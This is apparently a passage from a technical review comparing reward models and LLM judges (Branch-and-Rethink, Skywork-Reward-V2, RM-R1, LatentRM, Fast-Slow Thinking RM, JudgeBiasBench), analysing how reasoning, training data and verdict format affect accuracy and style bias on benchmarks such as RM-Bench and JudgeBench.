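The Branch-and-Rethink judge from *Think Twice* improved on RM-R1 with a smaller model. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that judges often spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none of them closely. Their judge works in two turns:

1. It picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer.
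2. It rereads both answers with those notes in view and gives a verdict. For factual and technical questions, its instructions rank correctness first, then process, then presentation.

Training uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for a wrong verdict and a much larger one for breaking the two-turn format.

The 14B version averages 85.9 on RM-Bench, with 92.0 on easy, 88.1 on normal and 77.6 on hard. That gives d ≈ 1.08 and b ≈ 0.32. Compared with the distilled 32B RM-R1 judge, it is more sensitive to substance but has a slightly larger style gap, at 14.4 points. By domain it scores 77.3 in chat, 92.6 in mathematics, 79.8 in code and 93.7 in safety. (One table in the paper gives its average as 86.1 and swaps the labels of the 14B and 32B distilled RM-R1 judges.)

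The two-turn design accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers merged both turns into one, the 14B judge still scored 85.2, well above the 81.5 of the distilled 14B RM-R1 judge. The rest of the gain must come from other changes, such as the newer Qwen3 base model or the added training data. Versions that added more rereading, with three or four turns, did worse than the two-turn version.

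The researchers illustrate the method with a coding item from RM-Bench that asks for a C++ function. The judge reports no critical errors in either answer and picks the first because its example program is active, while the second answer's is commented out. One answer in every RM-Bench code pair failed its unit tests, so the judge apparently missed the error and chose based on presentation, though the paper presents the choice as a fine distinction between two correct answers. The example doesn't show which answer was correct.

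The same paper lists a reasoning judge with a reversed style gap, so not all reasoning judges favour elaborate answers. The Llama 3.3 70B version of EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan and then carries it out, scores 81.1 on easy and 84.3 on hard.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the case for better data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the ordinary scalar design and the Bradley-Terry loss, and focused on the preference labels. They started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, more than 99% of which contain prompts or answers written by language models.

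The first stage covers about a million pairs. Language models describe each pair, noting the type of task, how objective the preference is and what a good answer needs. Human annotators then check a subset under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Their "gold" labels are used to test the reward model and guide further labelling.

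The researchers then repeat a cycle eight times. They train a scalar model, test it on the gold pairs, and retrieve unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or was less certain about. For each gold pair, they retrieve eight if the model gives the correct answer a probability p of 0.5 or less. Otherwise they retrieve 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. A group of language models labels the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

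The second stage extends this to the rest of the pool without further human work. A second scalar model, trained only on human-verified labels, checks the original labels. A pair is kept if its label matches the judgment of this model and that of either the best first-stage model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs remain.

The resulting models vary a great deal:

| Skywork-Reward-V2 model (2025) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | Average |
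|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 | 74.4 |

The experimental model achieved the often-quoted score of 96.0. It was trained on the 26 million curated pairs and on discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Human judges agreed with 92% of the swaps in a sample, but the researchers say they did not check this part of the data rigorously. The standard 8B model, trained only on the 26 million pairs, scores 92.8.

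That standard model has d ≈ 1.49 and b ≈ 0.39. The 2024 Skywork model, of the same size and Llama family, has d ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ 0.66. The standard model's b/d ratio of 0.26 matches that of the 32B RM-R1 judge, so a scalar model can become much less sensitive to style, relative to substance, without reasoning before each verdict.

The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version brought almost no improvement. In one test, filtering the data with language models, without human guidance, raised the average score across several benchmarks by only 0.1 points. In another, human labelling raised the average by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the answers, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol. Reward models trained on two sets of Arena votes scored 55.6 and 58.4 on RM-Bench.

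#### Checks for overlap with the test data

A score of 96.0 could mean that test items leaked into the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. This filter can't catch very short questions, so they later searched for runs of 5 to 13 tokens in both the prompts and the answers. A language model classified all the new matches as common phrases. These checks make direct copying unlikely, but a paraphrased test item could still get through.

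The scores also count against a simple leak. The Qwen3-8B model learned from the same 26 million pairs but scored 10 points lower than the Llama model. The Llama model also leads by 6 to 7 points on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, so its advantage isn't specific to RM-Bench. The paper does not explain why the Llama model does so much better.

#### Reasoning at labelling time

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar model that gives its verdict in a single pass, without reasoning, but it was trained on labels that reasoning helped produce. The labels came from people and other models, including reasoning models such as o4-mini and, later, models with web search.

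Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested the annotating models directly, combining their votes into one judge. This ensemble scored 89.0 on RM-Bench, below both 8B Llama models. On JudgeBench, where the two answers usually have similar styles and the errors are harder to find, it scored 87.8, compared with 80.0 for the standard model and 83.4 for the experimental one. Good labels seem to be enough for the 8B models to beat the ensemble when the main challenge is to ignore style, but the ensemble keeps an advantage when the judge has to solve a difficult problem.

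JudgeBench's domains support that reading:

| Reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

The two reasoning models clearly lead the scalar model on reasoning and coding but trail it on knowledge. JudgeBench requires a pairwise judge to be right with the two responses in both orders, which favours the scalar model. But this rule applies equally in every domain, so it can't explain why the ranking differs between them.

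### Standings in 2026

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) gives a judge written procedures and tools instead of relying on its reasoning alone. The judge first reads a document that explains how to evaluate an answer. It then opens only the resources it needs, such as a checklist, a reference answer or a Python sandbox. It records an observation and an assessment for each criterion before giving its verdict.

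| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B (2025) | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B standard (2025) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B experimental (2025) | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (June 2026) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Skill-RM scores far above RM-R1 and roughly level with the standard Skywork model, which is less than a third of Skill-RM's size. The experimental Skywork model beats Skill-RM on all three benchmarks. Skill-RM's scores can't be credited to reasoning alone, because it can run code to find a bug instead of having to find it by reading. These results don't cover the strongest chat models of late 2026.

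If the evaluation followed JudgeBench's two-order rule, RM-R1's low score of 56.1 means that it judged 56.1% of pairs correctly in both orders. On the rest, it was either wrong both times or gave inconsistent verdicts, so its accuracy in a single order could be anywhere from 56% to 78%.

Small judges still do badly on RewardBench 2. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Qwen3-4B graded answers against criteria written by another 4B model and averaged 47.6 over five domains, apparently every domain except ties. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model built on Qwen3-4B averages 77.1 without ties. Written criteria sometimes lowered scores. The judge Rubric-RM-4B scored 56.5 without criteria and 51.3 with criteria it wrote itself.

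### Differences in size, data, base model and computation

A few closer comparisons suggest that differences other than reasoning could contribute to the 13-point gap between INF-ORM and RM-R1. One is between two scalar models built on Gemma 2 9B but trained on different data. The baseline in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), trained on the older Skywork data, scored 87.6 on easy, 70.6 on normal and 42.4 on hard, so the old data still produces a wide style gap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained the other model on their curated data.

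| Main difference | What stays roughly the same | RM-Bench averages |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Scalar model on Gemma 2 9B | 66.9 with older data, 86.1 with curated data |
| Base model | Scalar model, curated data | 82.6 on Qwen3-8B, 92.8 on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Who ran the test | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70.9 in the RM-R1 paper, 75.4 in the Skywork paper |
| Kind of reward model | Qwen3-8B base | 82.6 for the scalar model, 85.0 for Branch-and-Rethink |

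Changing the data made a difference of 19 points, changing the base model 10, and changing the kind of reward model only 2.4. The last comparison understates what reasoning achieved, however. Branch-and-Rethink trained on about 51,000 preference pairs (400 steps of 128 prompts), roughly one five-hundredth of the scalar model's 26 million, yet it scored 76.1 on hard pairs against the scalar model's 70.1. Reasoning may therefore substitute for a very large set of curated labels, at least when the base model can already reason, as Qwen3-8B can.

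The third row shows the risk of combining tables from different papers. The two papers disagree more on hard pairs, where INF-ORM scores 44.8 in one and 54.0 in the other. Another scalar model, InternLM2-20B, scores 50.7 and 62.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average differs by 13.5 points, possibly because the papers used different prompts or versions. A difference of a few points between models from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

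RM-R1's training data may also have directly taught it to resist style. The data included about 8,500 pairs from a dataset that Chen and colleagues label as addressing length bias. Another 8,000 came from a coding dataset whose builders inserted bugs into working code, much as RM-Bench inserts errors into its chat answers. A scalar model trained on such pairs might also have a smaller style gap. But Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a 2024 scalar model associated with the length-bias data, had a gap of 34 points, so the length-bias data alone is unlikely to explain RM-R1's result.

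The reward models differ far more in computation than in accuracy. On two H100 GPUs, the NVIDIA team measured 0.25 seconds per verdict for INF-ORM, 10.3 for the instruction-tuned 32B RM-R1 judge and 15.9 for the 14B Branch-and-Rethink judge. At those speeds, a million verdicts made one after another would take about three days with INF-ORM and six months with Branch-and-Rethink, though batching and extra hardware would shorten both. Even the comparison on Qwen3-8B doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because only the Branch-and-Rethink judge sees both answers at once. Isolating it requires testing the same judge with and without reasoning, on the same pairs presented in the same way.

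## Experiments that switch reasoning on or off in the same model

Some language models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write reasoning before they answer. A researcher can run one judge twice on the same pairs, with the mode on and off. Size, base model and training data stay fixed, which removes most of the confounds in the benchmark comparisons.

### Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off

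In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning on and off. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed each pair of responses in both orders.

| Model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
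| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

On Chat Hard, where most of the wrong answers look attractive by design, thinking added 18.7 points at 4B and 13.5 at 1.7B. The 2.1-point gain at 0.6B could be chance, because a score on 456 pairs has a standard error of about 2 points. The 0.6B model also failed to give a readable verdict more often with thinking on (7.0%) than off (3.6%). But thinking raised its score on maths and code by 19 points, so the size at which thinking starts to help depends on the task.

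Thinking corrected 22.5% of the 4B model's Chat Hard verdicts but turned 4.0% from right to wrong. On maths and code combined, it corrected 16.6% and turned 1.7% from right to wrong. A smaller test of the 4B model in 23 languages showed a similar pattern. Its Chat Hard score rose from 56.5 to 67.3 with thinking, while its ordinary chat score stayed at 94.

More computation alone doesn't explain the improvement from thinking. Thinking raised the 4B judge's Chat Hard accuracy to 78.8 with 1.87 times the compute, while combining three verdicts without thinking tripled the compute and raised accuracy only to 61.7.

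Written instructions produced nearly half as much improvement as thinking. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, and these raised the 4B judge's score on Chat Hard to 68.9 without thinking. Most of the rubrics tell the judge to ignore length, and one puts correctness above eloquence. Some of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from applying the right criteria, which a prompt can also supply. However, the rubrics had an unfair advantage because Jayarao and colleagues knew which trap each set of pairs contained.

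That advantage is much larger on safety, where the rubrics beat thinking by 95.3 to 87.7 at 4B and by 84.5 to 71.7 at 1.7B. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the structured checklist. But the rubrics for harmful prompts state that the correct behaviour is to refuse, and the rubric for harmless prompts states that a response is required. The rubrics therefore already answer the hardest part of the question, so the result shows little about whether they are better than reasoning.

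#### What the cost figures show about the "off" setting

On Chat Hard, judging with thinking used 1.6 to 1.9 times as much compute as judging without it, depending on model size. On maths and code, it used 2.5 to 4.3 times as much. These totals include reading the prompt, which takes the same compute in both modes. For the 4B judge on Chat Hard, the compute for writing alone rose almost fivefold. Since a language model writes one token at a time, users would notice a bigger slowdown than the increase in total compute implies.

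The same figures imply that the 4B judge, with thinking off, still wrote text about 30% as long as its prompt, probably a brief explanation before its verdict. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that open models with a thinking switch still produce words like "wait" and "alternatively" when thinking is off. The Qwen3 experiment is therefore better understood as comparing long reasoning with short reasoning, and it may understate the difference between long reasoning and none.

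### Length and other misleading cues

Chat Hard can't show whether thinking reduced style bias or just made the judge better at finding errors. To test bias directly, Jayarao and colleagues sampled 1,000 RewardBench items and altered them. To test length bias, they told another model to pad the wrong answer with redundant sentences without changing the facts or style. In another test, they swapped the order of the two answers. In the rest, they added text to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer.

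The main measure is consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. When the wrong answer was padded, the 4B judge's consistency rose from 73.9% without thinking to 83.5% with it. Both figures are averages over Chat Hard and maths and code, the only categories in this test.

Consistency does not measure accuracy, since a judge can be perfectly consistent by picking the same wrong answer twice and becomes less consistent if it corrects a mistake. Some verdicts would also change without any alteration, because the judge samples its text with some randomness. One test, which adds an irrelevant remark about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. The last two columns below subtract the remark's effect from the effects of the other alterations.

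| Alteration (Qwen3-4B, Chat Hard) | Consistency, thinking off | Consistency, thinking on | Extra changed verdicts, off | Extra changed verdicts, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark | 84.1 | 89.1 | – | – |
| Padded wrong answer | 59.5 | 71.9 | 25 points | 17 points |
| Swapped order | 72.8 | 80.0 | 11 points | 9 points |
| "90% of people" claim | 79.2 | 84.4 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Named author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 85.7 | 83.7 | −2 points | 5 points |

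On this estimate, thinking removed about a third of the effect of padding and none of the effect of the popularity claim. The named author had no visible effect without thinking, but with thinking it changed more verdicts than the irrelevant remark did. That would fit the sceptical hypothesis that reasoning makes a judge responsive to new cues. But the evidence is weak, because an even sample of RewardBench would include only about 150 Chat Hard pairs, so a difference of 5 points could be noise.

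It is also unclear what the padding figures measure, because the study's text refers to consistency and the table's caption refers to accuracy. The irrelevant-remark row must show consistency, since a judge that is right on 60% of Chat Hard pairs is very unlikely to be right on 84% after a remark about an animal shelter is added. If the padding row shows accuracy instead, padding had almost no effect on the judge without thinking and lowered the thinking judge's accuracy by about 7 points.

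### Quick and slow verdicts from the same weights

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* offers a cleaner comparison because its quick mode writes no reasoning and the results include easy and hard accuracy on RM-Bench. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 preference pairs in two stages. The first stage taught the model to output "A" or "B" as its first token, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The second taught it to reason before the verdict when the prompt ended with the word "tie". The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The second stage barely changed the accuracy of the quick verdicts, so the same final model can be tested with and without reasoning.

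| Model and mode | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, quick | 77.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | −1.4 | 77.7 |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 0.7 | 84.6 |
| 8B, quick | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | −2.1 | 80.3 |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 2.1 | 88.2 |

Reasoning made this judge better at finding errors and raised its accuracy at every level of difficulty, but there was almost no style gap to close. In the earlier approximation, the 8B model's sensitivity to substance, d, rose from 0.86 to 1.20, while the influence of style, b, stayed near zero (−0.04 and 0.05).

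Most of the improvement came in maths and code, where the 8B model gained 13.7 and 10.9 points, compared with only 1.2 in chat. On JudgeBench, its accuracy rose from 58.6 to 77.6 on reasoning questions but slipped from 62.6 to 61.9 on knowledge questions. The 4B model's accuracy on knowledge questions fell further, from 63.6 to 58.0. When the model lacks the relevant fact, longer reasoning may only give it more chances to abandon a correct first answer. Across JudgeBench, reasoning changed 25.7% of the 8B model's quick verdicts from wrong to right and 18.1% from right to wrong.

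The extra accuracy is expensive. The 8B model took 0.12 seconds for a quick verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one.

### RM-R1's recipe and what each part adds

Switching a model's thinking mode on and off tests how reasoning affects its judgements while it makes them. Chen and colleagues instead compared ways of training a judge, including one that teaches it to give only the verdict.

Their recipe starts with an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model. The model learned to imitate reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for about 8,700 preference pairs. About a quarter of Claude's attempts were faulty, so the researchers gave those to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct verdict and trained the model on o3's corrected versions.

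Reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs follows, with the +1 and −1 rewards described earlier. The judge writes seven judgements per pair, and a formula turns each reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages that judgement:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. Each correct verdict then gets an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58, so each wrong verdict affects training more because wrong verdicts are rarer here. If all seven verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and the pair contributes nothing, so training concentrates on pairs where the verdicts differ.

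The prompt has the judge classify the task before evaluating the answers. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the answers against them. For maths, code and other multi-step reasoning problems, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. This resembles commit-first judging, in which a judge states its own answer before using the candidate answers, but here the judge has already read both candidates when it writes its solution.

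Chen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a 32B model and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat Hard | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3 | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 89.5 |
| With written criteria as well | 82.5 | 90.1 |
| With task sorting as well | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| With imitation of reasoning first (full RM-R1) | 83.1 | 91.4 |

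The RM-R1 paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that the other parts of its method are indispensable. But reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained in the average score, and 7.2 of the 8.8 points gained on Chat Hard. Each later addition raises the average by 0.6 or 0.7 points. The DeepSeek-distilled versions of RM-R1, including the strongest on RM-Bench, apparently use a plain judging prompt that doesn't instruct them to sort tasks or write criteria.

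Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning should help a judge avoid shortcuts. They assume that a shortcut such as length usually agrees with correctness, and that the two disagree more often in the judge's failures than in its successes. A judge trained to imitate only successful judgements therefore gets a smaller share of cases in which the shortcut fails than occurs across all attempts. For example, if 80% of attempts succeed, and the two disagree in 5% of successes and 30% of failures, they disagree in 10% of all attempts, twice the rate among successes. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about failures, and the argument doesn't establish how often that assumption holds for real preference data.

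#### Answer-only training on the same data

The ablation can't isolate the contribution of reasoning, because the step with the largest effect also added thousands of new preference labels. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same 32B model on the full dataset to give the verdict directly.

| Training of the 32B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
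| Imitation of reasoning, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Imitation of reasoning, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On RM-Bench, reasoning training beat answer-only training by 3.7 points. The middle row suggests that 1.3 of those points came from exposure to the stronger models' reasoning, even though the final judge wrote no reasoning. The other 2.4 came from writing reasoning and from reinforcement learning, which this comparison does not separate. The gain was 7.1 points on RMB and 0.5 on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues don't report easy and hard accuracy for the answer-only judges, so the 3.7-point gain could reflect better error detection, less style bias or both.

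This gain is much smaller than the 13-point gap between INF-ORM, the best scalar model in their comparison, and the strongest RM-R1 judge. The answer-only judge makes it possible to divide that gap into three steps:

| Reward model | RM-Bench average | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B scalar model | 70.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdicts only | 75.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RM-R1 training | 79.1 | 3.7 |
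| DeepSeek-distilled 32B, RM-R1 reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 4.8 |

The first 4.5 points can't come from written reasoning, because neither model produces any. They reflect a different base model, different data and the chance to compare two answers side by side. The last 4.8 points come from starting with DeepSeek's distilled model, which had already learned to reason. Reasoning could account for 8.5 of the 13 points if its effect includes that earlier training, but at most 3.7 if it doesn't.

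### LatentRM: reasoning that ends in a number

Comparisons between scalar models and reasoning judges usually change two things at once, because the judge both reasons and gives its verdict as text instead of a number. LatentRM (*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, July 2026) combines reasoning with a scalar score, which helps separate the effects of these two changes.

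LatentRM has two parts, both starting as copies of the same 4B Qwen3 model. The generator reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, writes criteria, evaluates each answer and gives it a written score from 0 to 10. The second copy has a scalar head in place of its word-predicting layer. It reads the prompt, the answers and the generator's evaluation. Just before the point where each answer's written score would appear, it produces a number, which LatentRM uses instead of the written score.

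Both parts train towards one objective:

maximise E[ log p(y | x, z) ], with z sampled from the generator given x

Here x is the prompt with its candidate answers, z is the written reasoning and y is the correct ranking. With two answers, p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the correct order. Suppose the scalar head scores the better answer 2 points higher after one piece of reasoning, but scores the answers equally after another. The log-probabilities of the correct order are −0.127 and −0.693, so training makes the generator more likely to write the first kind of reasoning. This reward depends on how far apart the scores are as well as which answer is ahead, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would depend only on whether the verdict was right.

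The researchers compared LatentRM with several alternatives built on the same 4B model. "Multitask" has the same two parts as LatentRM, but its generator is rewarded when the scores it writes rank the answers correctly. The text judge is trained with the same reward but has no scalar head. All the models except the untrained judge were trained on the same 43,000 examples. PPE Correctness, in the last column, tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers over incorrect ones on difficult questions.

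| Model | Reasoning | Verdict | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | no | number | 86.7 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 25.1 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Text judge, untrained | yes | text | 86.9 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 20.2 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Text judge, trained | yes | text | 86.2 | 81.9 | 75.9 | 10.3 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Multitask | yes | number | 82.0 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 1.9 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
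| LatentRM | yes | number | 83.5 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 2.2 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

When both models output a numeric score, adding reasoning raises hard accuracy from 61.6 to about 80 and nearly eliminates the style gap, so the scalar format does not cause the bias. However, the effect of reasoning is less certain than it looks, because the scalar baseline scores each answer separately while the other models are given all the answers together.

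The trained text judge and Multitask are both given all the answers and use the same reward for their reasoning, so they are better suited to testing the format of the verdict. Switching from text to a number changes the RM-Bench average by 0.4 points but reduces the style gap from 10.3 to 1.9. Easy accuracy falls by 4 points and hard accuracy rises by 4. The numeric verdict also does nearly 8 points better on PPE. One likely reason is that the scalar head can use the whole evaluation, even when the text verdict based on it is wrong. LatentRM's head often ranked the answers correctly when the written scores ranked them wrongly.

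Writing an evaluation isn't enough to eliminate the style gap. The untrained text judge writes criteria and assesses each answer, but its gap is still 20 points, close to the scalar model's 25. Training the judge halved its gap.

Reasoning did not help on every test. On PPE's instruction-following questions, the scalar model scored 64.1 and LatentRM 55.4. The scalar model also ranked held-out examples from the training sources better than the trained text judge did. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one, was 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the text judge and 0.71 for LatentRM. The scalar model's advantage over the text judge disappeared on RM-Bench.

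The scalar model had a style gap of 25 points even though the researchers had filtered its training data. They discarded the 40% of examples whose labels were easiest for small networks to predict from surface features of the text, which should have removed many of the pairs that teach a preference for length. All the results come from a single training run, so LatentRM's one-point lead over Multitask could easily be chance.

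### Model size and what remains unexplained

Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 training on 7B, 14B and 32B models and found that the larger ones improved more. Those gains reflect the whole recipe, including its preference labels. Turning on a thinking mode in a larger model often improves it much less.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions:

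| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1 | 74.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 75.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0 | 77.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3 | 83.0 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2 | 86.9 | +0.7 |

The 4B model in the first row has the same family and size as the one that gained 18.7 points on Chat Hard, so size alone can't explain the small change. Missing legal knowledge is a more plausible explanation, since a reference answer raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 8.3 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 5.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that thinking helps judges avoid "being misled by surface fluency", but their benchmark is poorly suited to showing this. Its better answers are a third longer on average, so a judge that preferred longer answers would usually be right.

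*Multi-Crit* (2025) found a clearer effect of size among judges that evaluate answers about images. Thinking improved two 8B models on every measure, but larger models gained little and may have become more biased. The gains were again larger on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended tasks.

These experiments show that reasoning itself can improve error detection in models from about 1.7B to 8B parameters, mainly in maths, code and tasks where the judge can check an answer against the instructions. At 32B, the RM-R1 comparison shows a gain of up to 4 points on RM-Bench, but part of it comes from the training method. The sparse evidence from thinking modes in larger models shows little benefit.

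The effect of reasoning on style bias is less clear. Reasoning reduced the effect of padding on Qwen3-4B, and LatentRM's style gap was far smaller than its scalar baseline's. But the 8B Fast-Slow model had almost no style gap even when it gave its verdict in the first token. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model uses the same Qwen3-8B base and has a gap of 21.8 points, despite learning from 26 million pairs. Something other than written reasoning must explain that difference, possibly the training data or the fact that the Fast-Slow model sees both answers at once. Training a scalar model on the Fast-Slow model's 20,000 pairs would help to show which.

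## Experiments that change style and hold substance fixed

Style-injection experiments vary style in a controlled way, which few tests that switch a judge's thinking on and off do. Those tests show how reasoning affects accuracy but reveal less about style. In a style-injection experiment, the experimenter takes a pair of answers with a known label, rewrites them so that only the style changes, and counts how many verdicts change. The padding test on Qwen3 did this on a small scale. JudgeBiasBench does it for 12 kinds of bias and tests generative, reasoning and scalar models on the same edits.

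### How JudgeBiasBench edits its pairs

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of answer pairs with human labels. Seven of the biases concern how an answer is written: its length, formatting, citations, confidence, agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse answer and removed or weakened it in the better one, with instructions to change nothing else. In a simple illustration, the correct answer reads "0.9 is greater than 0.11" and the wrong one becomes "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9".

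Two more biases concern identity, and their tests add an opening such as "I am a woman" only to the better answer. The last three tests leave both answers unchanged. They add a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, separate the answers with a phrase that suggests second thoughts, or swap the answers' order. These three require both answers in one prompt, so they don't apply to scalar models.

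Zhou and colleagues tested 7 scalar models and 11 generative judges, some of which reason at length. The chat models among them date from 2025 or earlier.

### The bias sensitivity rate

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

rate = (pairs judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the edit)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 16 of those 80 wrong after the edit, its rate is 20%. The 20 pairs it got wrong from the start don't count. Zhou and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate bias from plain error. They object to earlier benchmarks that counted arithmetic mistakes, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, as bias.

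The separation is incomplete, because a style edit more easily changes the verdict of a judge that barely notices errors. In the bell-curve approximation used earlier for RM-Bench, suppose that an edit always shifts the comparison by b = 0.3 towards the wrong answer. A judge with a sensitivity to substance of d = 0.5 then has a rate of 16%, compared with 10% for d = 1 and 5% for d = 1.5. Rates are therefore easiest to compare between judges of similar accuracy, and the strongest judges in the study are close, at 80% to 84% on the original pairs.

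### Whether reasoning judges are less sensitive

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias in generative judges, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which have three of the lowest overall rates. The overall rate covers all 12 biases for generative judges but only nine for scalar models. The third column below gives the rate recomputed over the nine shared biases, with each bias weighted by its number of pairs.

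| Judge | Kind | All 12 | Nine shared | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative, thinking optional | 10.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 11.8 | 12.0 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 12.3 | 14.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | generative | 12.4 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | generative, thinking optional | 22.2 | 20.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 |
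| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | – | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | – | 11.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (2024) | scalar | – | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | – | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

The figures don't support the claim very well. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, has an overall rate within a point of the rates for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and it does clearly better than both on the nine shared biases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does slightly better than Kimi-K2-Instruct on those biases, but its extended thinking is optional, so its result counts in favour of reasoning only if thinking was on.

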